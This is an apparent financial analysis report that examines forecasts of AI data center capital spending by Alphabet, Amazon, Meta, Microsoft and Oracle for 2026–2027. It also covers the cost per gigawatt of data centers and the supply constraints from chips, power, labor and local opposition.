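TrendForce's growth rates are a better basis for comparison than its dollar totals, because it added ByteDance to its list of companies during 2026. TrendForce's *CSP CapEx to Soar Past US$520 Billion in 2026* (2025) forecast that eight companies would increase their capex by 24%. Less than four weeks later, after the American companies reported their results, TrendForce's *CSP CapEx Expected to Exceed US$600 Billion in 2026* (2025) raised the forecast to 40%. It was 61% by the spring, and TrendForce's *North American AI Data Center Expansion Drives 2026 CapEx of Top Nine* (2026) raised it to 79% in May. TrendForce raised it again to 90% in August and 106% in October. From the same base, growth of 106% produces a total 66% higher than growth of 24%.

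The consensus forecast rose similarly, from $465 billion to $527 billion during a single earnings season, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). By March 2026 it was $667 billion, according to Longport's *$667 billion frenzy! Giant AI spending approaches its peak*, and it rose by another $127 billion by August.

Actual spending confirms that the December consensus was too low. Fitzgerald counts more than $515 billion of capex by the four largest companies in the first nine months of 2026. That is nearly as much as analysts had expected all the hyperscalers, including Oracle, to spend in the full year.

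Goldman based its upper estimate in the table on the same kind of historical comparison as its later $1.1 trillion figure. In December 2025 its strategists calculated that capex would need to reach $700 billion in 2026 to match the telecom boom of the late 1990s as a share of GDP, and that, based on past booms, it could exceed the consensus by up to $200 billion. The upper estimate came much closer than the consensus, but that is only one year of evidence for the method.

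Analysts also underestimated hyperscaler capex in 2024 and 2025. According to Goldman Sachs, they began each year expecting growth of about 20%, and actual growth was more than 50% both times. Vanguard's growth rates of 56% and 73% imply that spending finished about 30% above the forecast in 2024 and 44% above it in 2025. For 2026, Longport's figures imply that analysts entered the January earnings season expecting about $540 billion, and the August consensus is 47% higher. The gap has grown each year, even though analysts began 2026 forecasting faster growth, of about 31%.

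### Why the next forecast may not be too low

Analysts have underestimated capex for three years, so they may be too cautious. But adding 47% to ICICI Bank's $1.069 trillion and expecting $1.57 trillion in 2027 would be a mistake.

The five low forecasts for 2026 are closer to one observation than to five, because Citigroup, TrendForce and the analysts behind the consensus all failed to foresee that a handful of companies would decide to spend much more on AI. The underestimates for 2024, 2025 and 2026 also come from a single boom, so they show how analysts perform while a boom continues, but not when one ends. Hyperscaler capex last fell in 2023, by 3%, and forecasters who assume that next year will resemble this one will overestimate spending in a year like that.

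The forecasts that proved too low in 2024 and 2025 predicted 20% growth, and the June 2026 consensus for 2027 was similar, at 22%. ICICI Bank's figures imply 47%. The estimates behind them already allow for much more growth than earlier forecasts did, so raising them to correct for past underestimates could count the same correction twice.

Even an unbiased forecaster can be too low most of the time. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance the boom continues and the companies spend $1.2 trillion next year, and a 20% chance it ends and they spend $600 billion. The probability-weighted average is $1.08 trillion. A forecaster who publishes that average has an 80% chance of being $120 billion too low and a 20% chance of being $480 billion too high, so the errors average out to zero. If the odds were the same every year, there would be about a 50% chance of three underestimates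 in a row.

Some of the recent increases also reflect higher prices. Between August and October, TrendForce raised its forecast of 2026 capex growth from 90% to 106%, but its forecast of growth in AI server shipments rose only from nearly 31% to 32.2%. Forecasts based on the number of servers could therefore have been almost right about the amount of equipment but too low in dollars. If component prices fall, later forecasts would be too high for the same reason.

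Some revisions have been downward. In October, the top of the four largest companies' combined guidance range for 2026 fell from $745 billion to $740 billion, while the bottom stayed at $720 billion. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. The change is small, but analysts could not have predicted the delay by extending a trend.

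Given the record, the projection is best read with a wide range of error in both directions. Excluding Goldman's upper estimate, forecasts of total capex from late 2025 missed by about 30% to 65%. If ICICI Bank's projection for 2027 is too high by only $69 billion, or about 6% of the forecast, spending will not pass $1 trillion.

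## Do the companies' results and plans support the figures for 2026 and 2027?

The companies' plans add up to about $790 billion to $820 billion of capex in calendar 2026. ICICI Bank's figure of $729 billion is too low for the calendar year, though it is about right if the companies' fiscal years are added together. Its 2027 figure of $1.069 trillion looks reachable. From July to September the five companies were spending at a rate of roughly $910 billion to $925 billion a year, and to reach that figure their average rate in 2027 would have to be 16% to 18% higher. But their statements about 2027 mostly give a direction but no amount, and they could still delay much of the spending.

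### How guidance for 2026 changed

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft reported their July-to-September results between October 21 and October 29, two to three weeks after the ICICI story appeared. Their guidance for 2026 had mostly changed before then.

| Company | Before July | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Up to $185bn (February) | $195bn to $205bn | Unchanged |
| Amazon | $200bn (February) | $220bn | Unchanged |
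| Meta | $115bn to $135bn (January), then $125bn to $145bn | $130bn to $145bn | $135bn to $145bn |
| Microsoft | $190bn | About $175bn | About $170bn |

Meta changed its capex range three times, but only the first change raised the top. Meta (2026) raised the bottom by $5 billion in July, and *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that it did so again in October. Meta was becoming more certain that its spending would be high, but it was not planning to spend more than its earlier maximum.

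Microsoft cut its guidance twice, in July because of the change in lease accounting and in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering data center capacity. It spent $45.2 billion in the quarter, while analysts had expected $50.7 billion, according to *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社. That shortfall is about as large as the cut to the full-year figure, so Microsoft doesn't seem to expect to catch up by December.

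Amazon and Meta both attribute their spending to demand. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors in October that customers were taking new computing capacity almost as fast as Amazon installed it (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, Associated Press). On Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg said Meta was investing aggressively to meet growing use of AI in its products and businesses. Higher prices for components such as memory also made the same plans more expensive.

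### What they have spent so far

To meet their guidance, Alphabet and Meta need a much bigger final quarter, while Amazon needs a smaller one.

| Company | January to June | July to September | Left for October to December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $80.6bn | $51.4bn | $63bn to $73bn |
| Amazon | $92bn to $103bn (estimate) | $75.9bn | $41bn to $52bn (estimate) |
| Meta | $50.9bn | $34.9bn | $49bn to $59bn |
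| Microsoft | About $75bn (estimate) | $45.2bn | Over $50bn |

Alphabet's capex rose from $35.7 billion in the first quarter to $44.9 billion in the second and $51.4 billion in the third. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, calculates that it must spend another $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan. That would be 23% to 42% more than in the third quarter. Its capex has grown by between 14% and 28% in each of the past four quarters, so the bottom of the range is plausible, but the top would require a larger increase than any of those. If capex grows by 14% again, as it did in the third quarter, Alphabet will spend about $191 billion for the year, slightly less than its guidance.

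Meta needs an even steeper rise, of 41% to 70%. It has managed a similar rise once this year, from $19.8 billion in the first quarter to $31.1 billion in the second. Its June accounts also suggest that it had yet to pay for some of its new equipment. The recorded value of Meta's property and equipment grew by $49.3 billion in the first half, after about $12.4 billion of depreciation, which implies that it added nearly $62 billion of assets. It paid only $49.1 billion in cash for them over those six months. The rest is probably a mixture of new finance leases and equipment that Meta had received but not yet paid for. The unpaid part will enter its capex later.

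Amazon's numbers are the hardest to reconcile. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and free cash flow of minus $42.4 billion for the year to September, so its capex was $210.7 billion. That period includes the last quarter of 2025. Amazon spent $128 billion in all of 2025, and if a quarter to a third of that fell in the last quarter, it had spent $168 billion to $179 billion of its $220 billion for 2026 by the end of September.

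That leaves $41 billion to $52 billion for the final quarter, at least 31% less than the $75.9 billion Amazon spent in the third. The third-quarter figure comes from 鲍's *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*, a Chinese account of the earnings call. It may include some spending that Amazon's free cash flow leaves out, such as costs later offset by incentives. Large payments may also have fallen in the same quarter by chance. If neither explanation is right, Amazon is likely to overshoot. If it spent as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, its 2026 total would be between $244 billion and $255 billion.

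### Converting Microsoft and Oracle to calendar 2026

Microsoft's full-year figure already covers calendar 2026, which is the second half of its fiscal 2026 and the first half of its fiscal 2027. 陆 (2026), in *微软最新财报出炉*, reports the figure as about $170 billion for "2026" without specifying calendar or fiscal year, but fiscal 2026 had ended in June, and the figure replaces a calendar-year figure of $175 billion.

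1. The calendar-year total is about $170 billion.
2. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion from July to September.
3. It expects to spend more than $50 billion from October to December.
4. Subtracting both leaves about $75 billion, or slightly less, for January to June.

If the $170 billion is instead for fiscal 2027, about $75 billion would be left for the first half of calendar 2027. Spending would have to fall from more than $50 billion a quarter to about $37 billion, and Microsoft's results contain no other sign of such a drop.

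Oracle spent $55.7 billion in the year to May 2026 and plans to spend up to $95 billion in the year to May 2027. It gives no calendar-year figure, so converting these amounts to calendar years requires an assumption.

1. Five of the twelve months of the first year fall in calendar 2026, and five-twelfths of $55.7 billion is $23.2 billion.
2. Seven months of the second year fall in calendar 2026, and seven-twelfths of $95 billion is $55.4 billion.
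3. The total is $78.6 billion.

Oracle's spending has been rising, so it was probably above average in the last months of the first year and below average in the first months of the second. These two errors offset each other, and they cancel exactly if spending rises by the same dollar amount every month. The $95 billion is a bigger uncertainty because it is the most Oracle expects to spend. If Oracle spends only $80 billion, its total for calendar 2026 falls to about $70 billion.

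### Is $729 billion too low?

| Company | Calendar 2026 |
|---|---|
| Alphabet | $195bn to $205bn |
| Amazon | About $220bn |
| Meta | $135bn to $145bn |
| Microsoft | About $170bn |
| Oracle | $70bn to $79bn |
| **Total** | **$790bn to $819bn** |

ICICI Bank's figure is $61 billion to $90 billion below this range. Before Meta's results, analysts' forecasts for technology infrastructure spending in 2026 averaged $790 billion, according to Melissa Otto of S&P Global, whom Gerut quotes. That average agrees with the lower end of the range.

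Guidance issued after the ICICI report doesn't explain the gap. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion, Microsoft cut its figure by $5 billion, and Alphabet and Amazon left theirs unchanged. The midpoint of the four companies' combined guidance fell from $732.5 billion to $730 billion. With Oracle included, the July guidance already added up to about $800 billion or more.

The difference between fiscal and calendar years still explains the gap much better. Switching to calendar years adds about $54 billion for Microsoft and $23 billion for Oracle. With the October guidance, the fiscal-year total is $731.6 billion, less than 1% above ICICI Bank's figure.

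The final total could still fall outside the range. Alphabet and Meta could fall short because they need such a large increase in one quarter, and Amazon could exceed its guidance by $24 billion to $35 billion if it only matches its third-quarter spending in the fourth. But for calendar-year spending to total $729 billion, the companies would have to spend at least $61 billion less than planned, with only one quarter left.

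### From the latest quarter to $1.069 trillion

Multiplying the companies' capex in the latest quarter by four gives an annual rate, which is what they would spend in a year at that pace. Oracle's part is an estimate based on its calendar 2026 total and its plan for the year to May 2027.

| Company | July to September 2026 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | $205bn |
| Amazon | $75.9bn | $304bn |
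| Meta | $34.9bn | $140bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | $181bn |
| Oracle | $20bn to $24bn | $80bn to $95bn |
| **Total** | **$227bn to $231bn** | **$909bn to $924bn** |

To spend $1.069 trillion in 2027, the companies would need to average $267 billion a quarter, 16% to 18% more than they spent in the latest quarter. They could reach that total if capex grew by 4% to 5% every quarter until the end of 2027. Alphabet's capex grew by 14% in the latest quarter and Meta's by 12%. To pass $1 trillion, the companies would need to spend an average of 8% to 10% more per quarter than in the latest one.

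Amazon's unusual quarter may make this look easier than it is. If the company keeps to $220 billion for 2026, it will spend an average of only about $61 billion a quarter in the second half. Using that average instead of $75.9 billion lowers the five companies' annual rate to about $860 billion and raises the required increase to roughly 24%. That is still much less than the 47% growth implied by ICICI Bank's two figures, because the bank's total for 2026 is so far below the current rate.

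The result is similar if the 2027 figure also follows fiscal years. If Oracle spends the full $95 billion and Microsoft stays at $50 billion a quarter until June 2027, bringing Microsoft's fiscal-year total to about $195 billion, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta would have to spend $779 billion between them in 2027 to reach that figure. That is 37% to 42% more than their guidance for 2026 and about 20% more than their latest annual rate. Their growth this year is far larger. Amazon's capex will rise by about 70% if it meets its guidance, and at the midpoints of their guidance ranges, Meta's will nearly double and Alphabet's will more than double.

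### What the companies have said about 2027

Amazon expects its capex to rise "significantly" in 2027, according to 鲍's account of the October call. Bleeker (2026) reports in *Meta’s CFO Says “Our Expectation Is That Compute Will Be Even More* that Alphabet used the same word about its own 2027 capex in April.

Amazon's revenue forecast gives a rough idea of what "significantly" might mean. The company projects that AWS will grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, after growing by 39% in the latest quarter. At that steady rate, AWS would add about 40% more new revenue each year than the year before. If each new dollar of revenue requires as much capex as it does now, Amazon's capex would also have to grow by about 40%, to $308 billion, which is almost exactly four times its latest quarterly spending. The estimate is crude because Amazon also buys warehouses, robots and satellites, and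 it has to build data centers before they earn anything. The amount would be lower if computing became cheaper and higher if growth sped up after 2028.

Meta has been less definite. In April, Zuckerberg and the chief financial officer, Susan Li, hinted at higher spending without committing to it. According to DolphinResearch's notes on the July call, *META (Minutes* (2026), the company gave no capex guidance for 2027 but is racing to build computing capacity over the next two years. Oracle's plan covers the first five months of 2027. Microsoft expects to spend $50 billion or more from October to December, and four quarters at that rate would come to at least $200 billion.

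If Amazon spends $308 billion, Microsoft $200 billion and Oracle $95 billion, Alphabet and Meta would have to spend the other $466 billion. Their combined guidance for 2026 is $330 billion to $350 billion, so their spending would need to grow by 33% to 41%. To meet that guidance, they have to spend $112 billion to $132 billion in the final quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $449 billion to $529 billion. Their fourth-quarter spending, which they will report in early 2027, is therefore a good early test of the 2027 projection.

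### How binding the plans are

Unlike guidance, contracts oblige a company to spend, and the companies have signed a great many. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031. That is more than five times its planned capex for 2026, but it shouldn't be treated as future capex, because commitments of this sort can include rent, electricity and services as well as equipment. The total also doesn't show how much falls due in 2027.

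The $662 billion of leases that Moody's counted at the end of 2025 have the same limitation. A hyperscaler that has signed a lease generally owes the rent whether or not it fills the building with servers, though it could try to sublet the space or pay the landlord to end the contract. Even a lease that is never counted as capex gives the company a reason to buy servers, because an empty data center earns nothing to cover the rent.

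Customers' contracts also give the companies a reason to keep building, because a cloud company that stopped could not deliver all the computing it has sold. AWS had a contracted backlog of $578 billion in September, 鲍 reports, and Microsoft's was $677 billion, up 73% in a year, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). Microsoft's total also includes software subscriptions, which need much less new equipment. Amazon's list of new AWS agreements for the quarter includes Meta and Oracle, so some of the demand comes from the hyperscalers themselves. If Meta decided to spend less on AI, it might cut both its own capex and what it rents from others.

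Meta probably has the most freedom to slow down, because it builds mainly for its own use and has committed little computing capacity to outside customers. Zuckerberg said in July that other companies were offering to buy Meta's capacity for well above what it had cost. While such offers last, Meta could rent out capacity it doesn't need instead of canceling projects. But the offers would probably disappear in a downturn, when Meta would be most likely to want them.

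How much a company can cut depends on how far each project has gone. It can drop a site it has announced but signed no construction contract for, and lose little beyond the cost of land and design. Stopping a half-finished building is more expensive, because the money already spent earns nothing until work resumes. The company must pay for equipment that has arrived. The cost of canceling servers on order depends on the terms with the supplier, while servers the company has not yet ordered can be left out of next year's budget.

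Joint projects are harder to classify. In July Meta announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock to develop a one-gigawatt data center in El Paso, Texas. If the venture pays for the building and Meta rents it, much of the construction cost would stay out of Meta's capex, but Meta could owe rent for years. Canceling such a project might save a lot of money without reducing reported capex much.

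Short-lived equipment, mainly processors, made up about 75% of Microsoft's capex in the latest quarter, up from 50% a year earlier. Total capex grew by 30%, so spending on this equipment nearly doubled, from about $17 billion to $34 billion. Spending on buildings and other long-lived assets fell by about a third, to $11 billion, though the July change in lease accounting probably caused part of that fall. The shift makes Microsoft's spending more flexible, because it can adjust server orders faster than construction, but it also needs enough buildings for the servers.

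A fairly modest cut could keep the 2027 total below $1 trillion. Suppose the five companies plan to spend $1.069 trillion evenly over the year, with 60% going to processors and servers, the share FactSet gives for data center spending in 2026. They would buy about $320 billion of that equipment in the second half. If they decided in the spring to cut those purchases by 22%, and their suppliers agreed, they would spend just under $1 trillion for the year even if they finished every building on schedule.

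## What would the money buy, and can that much be built?

At October 2026 prices, $1.069 trillion would buy between 20 and 27 gigawatts of AI data centers, depending on how much of the money goes to AI and how many buildings the companies rent. Chipmakers and builders can probably supply that much in 2027, though higher prices may account for nearly half of the growth in spending. Shortages of power, workers and sites mostly cause delays, and are a bigger risk to the projection for 2028 to 2030 than to the figure for 2027.

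### The parts of a data center

The industry measures a data center's size by the most electrical power it can draw. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a 200-megawatt site running continuously uses as much electricity as 170,000 average American households. A one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) site would use as much as 850,000 households do.

Most of the cost is in the racks, the tall cabinets that hold the processors. A traditional server rack often draws 5 to 10 kilowatts, while Nvidia's new Vera Rubin rack holds 72 AI processors and draws about 220 kilowatts. One gigawatt of data center filled with Vera Rubin racks costs $39.5 billion, according to a breakdown that the research firm Bernstein published in October, as reported by Cailian Press (财联社).

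| Part | Cost per gigawatt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | $14.1bn | 36% |
| Memory and storage | $6.4bn | 16% |
| Networking | $4.2bn | 11% |
| Rest of the racks | $2.1bn | 5% |
| Land and buildings | $4.5bn | 11% |
| Power equipment | $3.2bn | 8% |
| Other electrical and mechanical equipment | $3.2bn | 8% |
| Cooling equipment | $1.8bn | 5% |
| **Total** | **$39.5bn** | **100%** |

The first four rows are Bernstein's costs for one rack multiplied by 3,557, the number of racks a gigawatt can run after powering cooling and other equipment. These rows make up 68% of the total. Van Nieuwerburgh, whose estimate uses an earlier Nvidia rack, also attributes about two-thirds of the cost to computing equipment.

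The total cost per gigawatt varies less between chips than the price per rack does. Google's TPU v7 system costs $2.7 million, compared with $7.5 million for a Vera Rubin rack, but it draws much less power, so it takes 9,783 of them to use a gigawatt. The total cost is then $39.0 billion. Bernstein's cheapest design, built around OpenAI's Jalapeno chip, comes to $34.6 billion. Bernstein warns that its figures for Google and OpenAI are less certain because both companies disclose less than Nvidia.

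### What one gigawatt costs

Other estimates run from about $30 billion to $80 billion per gigawatt. Bloomberg Intelligence put a one-gigawatt site in Abilene, Texas, at more than $30 billion, according to IT之家's *彭博行业研究分析AI数据中心成本* (2026), and Van Nieuwerburgh gets about $41 billion. Bank of America's October estimate, covered in Reuters' *Data center spending to more than double to $2.1 trillion by 2028* (2026), is equivalent to $49 billion per gigawatt, or $57 billion for specialized AI sites. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which sells the most expensive part, gives the highest estimate, $60 billion to $80 billion, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*.

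Mujtaba, in *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, reports an estimate of $47 billion per gigawatt from Young Liu, chairman of the server maker Foxconn. The estimate is probably not independent of Bernstein's, because both count 3,557 racks and Liu's price of $9.1 million per rack is the one Bernstein used before cutting it to $7.5 million in October.

| Estimate | Cost of one gigawatt | What $1.069tn would buy |
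|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg Intelligence, via IT之家 | Over $30bn | Under 36 GW |
| Bernstein, via 财联社 | $34.6bn to $39.5bn | 27 to 31 GW |
| Van Nieuwerburgh | About $41bn | 26 GW |
| Foxconn's chairman, via Mujtaba | Up to $47bn | At least 23 GW |
| Bank of America, via Reuters | $49bn, or $57bn for AI sites | 22 GW, or 19 GW |
| Nvidia's chief executive, via The Daily Star | $60bn to $80bn | 13 to 18 GW |

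Forecasters also count gigawatts differently. Bernstein and Van Nieuwerburgh count all the power a site draws, while Epoch AI counts only the power available to the computers. Van Nieuwerburgh's example campus costs $8.2 billion and draws 200 megawatts, of which 167 reach the computers. That is $41 million per megawatt of total power, or $49 million per megawatt of computer power. The second figure matches Bank of America's, so the bank may be counting only computer power.

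### From dollars to gigawatts

Dividing $1.069 trillion by Bernstein's figure of $39.5 billion per gigawatt gives 27 gigawatts. This assumes that the companies spend all their capex on new AI data centers, own every building, use Vera Rubin racks and pay October 2026 prices. The first two assumptions are certainly wrong, and they push the result in opposite directions.

If 75% of capex goes to AI, the share IEEE ComSoc gave for 2026, the companies would have $802 billion for AI data centers, enough for 20 gigawatts. But when a company rents a building under a lease that stays out of capex, its capex covers only the racks, at about $26.8 billion per gigawatt. If half the new capacity went into such buildings, the average cost would fall to about $33 billion per gigawatt, and $802 billion would pay for 24 gigawatts.

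Some of the 2027 spending will go to sites that open in 2028, and some will replace old servers in existing buildings, so not all of it would add new capacity that year.

### How much of the increase is price?

ICICI Bank's figures imply that hyperscalers' spending will grow by 47% in 2027, but the amount of equipment they get will grow by less if prices rise. If prices rose by 15%, they would get about 28% more equipment (1.47 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.28).

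Servers became much more expensive in 2026. According to figures from the research firm IDC, cited by EconoTimes, server revenue in the second quarter was 52% higher than a year earlier, while the number of servers sold was only 15.4% higher, so average revenue per server rose 32%.

Forecasts for 2027 imply a similar rise. TrendForce expects AI server revenue to grow from $479 billion in 2026 to nearly $920 billion in 2027 while shipments grow by almost 36%, which means 41% more revenue per server. Gartner expects spending on AI servers to grow 81%, from $527.6 billion to $957.2 billion, according to IANS's *Global AI spending to hit $4 trillion in 2027* (2026), and attributes part of that growth to memory costs. Gartner's figures and TrendForce's shipment forecast together imply a 33% rise in spending per server.

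| Measure of price | Price rise | Extra equipment from 47% more spending |
|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 15% | 28% |
| Revenue per server, second quarter of 2026 (IDC) | 32% | 12% |
| Spending per AI server, 2027 (Gartner and TrendForce) | 33% | 10% |
| Revenue per AI server, 2027 (TrendForce) | 41% | 4% |
| Cost per gigawatt, older to newer Nvidia racks (Bernstein) | 8% | 36% |

Prices per server exaggerate inflation because servers are getting bigger. By Bernstein's estimates, a Vera Rubin rack costs 82% more than the older GB200 rack, but it draws more power, so a gigawatt of data center costs only 8% more. That comparison probably understates inflation, because Bernstein appears to have priced both racks at about the same date, which leaves out the rise in component prices over the year.

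Dell's results are further evidence that higher prices explain only part of the growth. Its AI server revenue in the quarter ending in July 2026 was double that of a year earlier, and the company attributed this mainly to selling more units and less to higher prices.

A reasonable middle estimate applies IDC's 32% price increase only to processors and servers, which make up about 60% of data center spending by FactSet's count. If all other prices stayed the same, total costs would rise by 19%, and 47% more spending would buy 23% more. Bernstein forecasts nearly the same growth in supply. It expects worldwide shipments of AI equipment, measured by the data center power they need, to rise from 35.5 gigawatts in 2026 to 43.3 gigawatts in 2027, or 22%. If the hyperscalers' share of shipments stays the same, nearly half of their extra spending would go to higher prices. Their computing power would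 still grow faster than 22%, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

ICICI Bank's projection also looks cautious next to Gartner's. Gartner expects spending on AI servers alone to rise by $430 billion in 2027, while ICICI Bank expects the five companies' total capex to rise by $340 billion. Both can be right only if other buyers, such as smaller cloud companies and Chinese firms, account for much of Gartner's increase.

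### Chips and memory

A shortage of chips or memory first raises the cost of building. Suppose the companies want 47% more equipment but factories can make only 20% more. If prices rise 22.5% as the companies compete for it, they will spend exactly what ICICI Bank projects but get less than half of the extra equipment they wanted. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to reduce the amount of computing built than the dollars spent.

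Memory makes up 16% of Bernstein's cost per gigawatt. If its price doubled, a gigawatt would cost about $46 billion, and $1.069 trillion would buy 23 gigawatts instead of 27. In its latest revisions, Bernstein raised its assumed price for DRAM, ordinary working memory, by 11% and cut its assumed price for HBM4, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, by 36%. Dell'Oro expects heavy demand to make memory and storage scarcer and more expensive, according to Quinn's *Hyperscalers Push Global Data Centre Capex Toward $1.7 Trillion*. It also expects manufacturers to respond with designs that use these parts more efficiently.

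If factories fall far enough behind, the shortage also delays spending. In the quarter to July, Dell took $60.9 billion of orders for AI servers but recorded $16.4 billion of AI-server revenue. Its unfilled orders reached $95 billion, almost six quarters of sales at that pace. Some customers may have ordered early for delivery in 2027 or later, so the gap may overstate the shortage. Advance payments to suppliers, by contrast, can bring capex forward.

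Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, think memory and processors could become the main constraint in 2027 and 2028, ahead of power and buildings. In that case finished data centers would stand partly empty while their owners waited for servers.

### Grid connections, turbines and transformers

Power shortages delay data centers much more than they raise costs. Epoch AI models the yearly cost of a one-gigawatt data center, including a share of its construction cost, at $8.5 billion. Its assumptions imply an electricity bill of about $590 million, or 7% of the total. A company can afford to pay twice the usual price for power to get a site running sooner, but it can't run the site without a grid connection or its own generators.

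Turbines and transformers are also cheap compared with a data center's computers. An earlier Bernstein breakdown, described in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, put generators and turbines at about 6% of a data center's cost and transformers at about 5%. If both became 50% more expensive, the total would rise by less than 6%. But a late transformer can delay an entire data center. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, has warned about transformers and grid connections, according to The Energy Mag's *AI Data Centers to Draw $31.6 Trillion Through 2050, PwC Says*.

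New power supply looks sufficient for 2027 but tight after that. Moody's expects American data centers to need 45 gigawatts of new generation through 2030, including more than 30 from gas, at a cost of $110 billion. (The $140b in the headline of The Straits Times' *America’s AI boom needs $140b in new power plants, new estimate shows* (2026) is in Singapore dollars.) Yet Bernstein expects the United States to add 44 gigawatts of data centers in only two years, 18 in 2026 and 26 in 2027. Existing power plants can cover some of this demand, and data centers seldom draw their maximum power. But if both forecasts are right, the new plants would have little power left for data centers added from 2028 to 2030, when ICICI Bank still expects capex above $1 trillion a year.

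The IEA's worldwide forecast is just as hard to reconcile with the projection. The IEA expects data centers to use 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 485 in 2025. Hyperscalers would account for part of that 465 terawatt-hour increase.

1. ICICI Bank's projection implies at least $3.07 trillion of capex from 2027 to 2029.
2. If 75% of it buys AI data centers at $39.5 billion per gigawatt, the companies will add 58 gigawatts.
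3. If those sites run at 71% of their capacity on average, the rate Epoch AI assumes, they will use about 360 terawatt-hours a year.

Three years of spending by five companies would therefore account for more than three-quarters of the IEA's five-year increase for the whole world. That would leave 100 terawatt-hours for everything the companies opened in 2026 and everything anyone else built. The IEA considers faster growth unlikely because of bottlenecks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Demand Could Lift Data Center Spending to $2.1 Trillion by 2028* (2026).

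The forecasts could still be compatible if prices keep rising, so that each trillion dollars buys fewer gigawatts, or if much of the later spending replaces old servers and needs little new power. Otherwise, either the IEA's forecast of electricity use is too low or ICICI Bank's forecast of capex is too high.

### Construction labor

A shortage of builders raises costs slightly and delays much of the spending to later years. Abhijit Dubey, head of the technology services company NTT Data, said in October that electricians and skilled technicians were earning more than most office workers, according to Business Standard's *Data centre demand to outstrip supply as AI usage grows, say experts* (2026). But land and buildings are only 11% of Bernstein's total, so even a 30% increase in their cost would raise the total by little more than 3%.

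Delays are the larger problem. A data center typically takes 18 to 24 months to build once it has its permits. Goldman Sachs found that only about 72% of data centers due to open within a year have historically opened on time, and its analysts expect about 60% of the next year's capacity to do so. Shortages of labor and supplies are the most common causes of delay.

If a building is late, its owner may put off buying racks for it, which delays capex. If 40% of the capacity due in 2027 opened three months late, with openings spread evenly through the year, a tenth of the year's capacity would slip into 2028. If all capex went to data centers like Bernstein's and the companies waited to buy the racks, about $72 billion of spending would slip too, and the 2027 total would fall from $1.069 trillion to just under $1 trillion.

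But the same delays in 2026 would have pushed about $49 billion of that year's purchases into 2027, so the net loss would be only $23 billion. Delays reduce a year's capex by a large amount only if they are worse than they were the year before. Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October is a small example of this.

### Local opposition

Opponents of data centers have so far delayed or relocated projects more than they have reduced total spending. On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 American states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They sided against data centers in all but one, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026). In Ohio, which had 21 of the measures, towns such as Granville and Piqua banned data centers entirely, while Defiance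 and three others banned any that use more than 25 megawatts.

A developer blocked by one town's ban can look for a site elsewhere, but that is becoming harder. Aton (2026), in *Coming to a county near you*, found in August that most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction.

State rules matter more because they cover far more land. New York has imposed a moratorium on hyperscale data centers, and Texas has stopped connecting new ones to its grid until an audit of the grid operator is complete, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026), a law firm's guide for developers. The election may bring tighter limits in Texas. Ruddock's *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (2026) reports that Gina Hinojosa, the governor-elect, had urged the sitting governor to declare a moratorium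 until the legislature could pass restrictions.

Pennsylvania also raises costs by requiring developers to pay for their own energy infrastructure. By Moody's figures, new power generation costs about $2.4 billion per gigawatt, so paying for all of it would add about 6% to Bernstein's $39.5 billion. Texas could end its sales tax exemption for data centers, as its senator-elect, James Talarico, wants. The research group Good Jobs First projects that the exemption will cost the state almost $3.3 billion. Even if the companies had to pay that whole sum in 2027, it would equal 0.3% of their projected capex.

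Estimates of the value of blocked or delayed projects are inconsistent. McGuireWoods puts the projects that local governments have blocked or delayed at $64 billion as of August. The research group Data Center Watch counted $130 billion in the first three months of 2026 alone, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Data Center Spending to Reach $31.6 Trillion by 2050 on AI Boom*. The two estimates must use different periods or definitions. Both combine blocked projects with delayed ones, and they may include projects that developers would have dropped anyway. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and build only at the best site.

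Companies can also build abroad. Bernstein thinks power and policy constraints in the US may already be pushing construction to other countries. A hyperscaler's capex includes its foreign data centers, so building abroad would change where the money is spent without lowering the total. Spending would fall only if enough large US states and foreign governments imposed limits at the same time.

### Will supply keep up in 2027?

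Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis make the most detailed case that this much will be built. They expect the world to add about 50 gigawatts of data centers in 2027. They have identified 40 large campuses, totaling more than 24 gigawatts, that are well into construction and due in 2027. Most are more than half finished and already have their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. They also count almost $1 trillion of binding data center leases signed in 2026.

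SemiAnalysis sells this data, so it has a commercial interest in defending its forecast. But half-built campuses are much stronger evidence than company announcements, and the firm says its model already allows for late deliveries and labor shortages. The campuses also aren't typical of the projects behind Goldman's 60% estimate, many of which are at an earlier stage.

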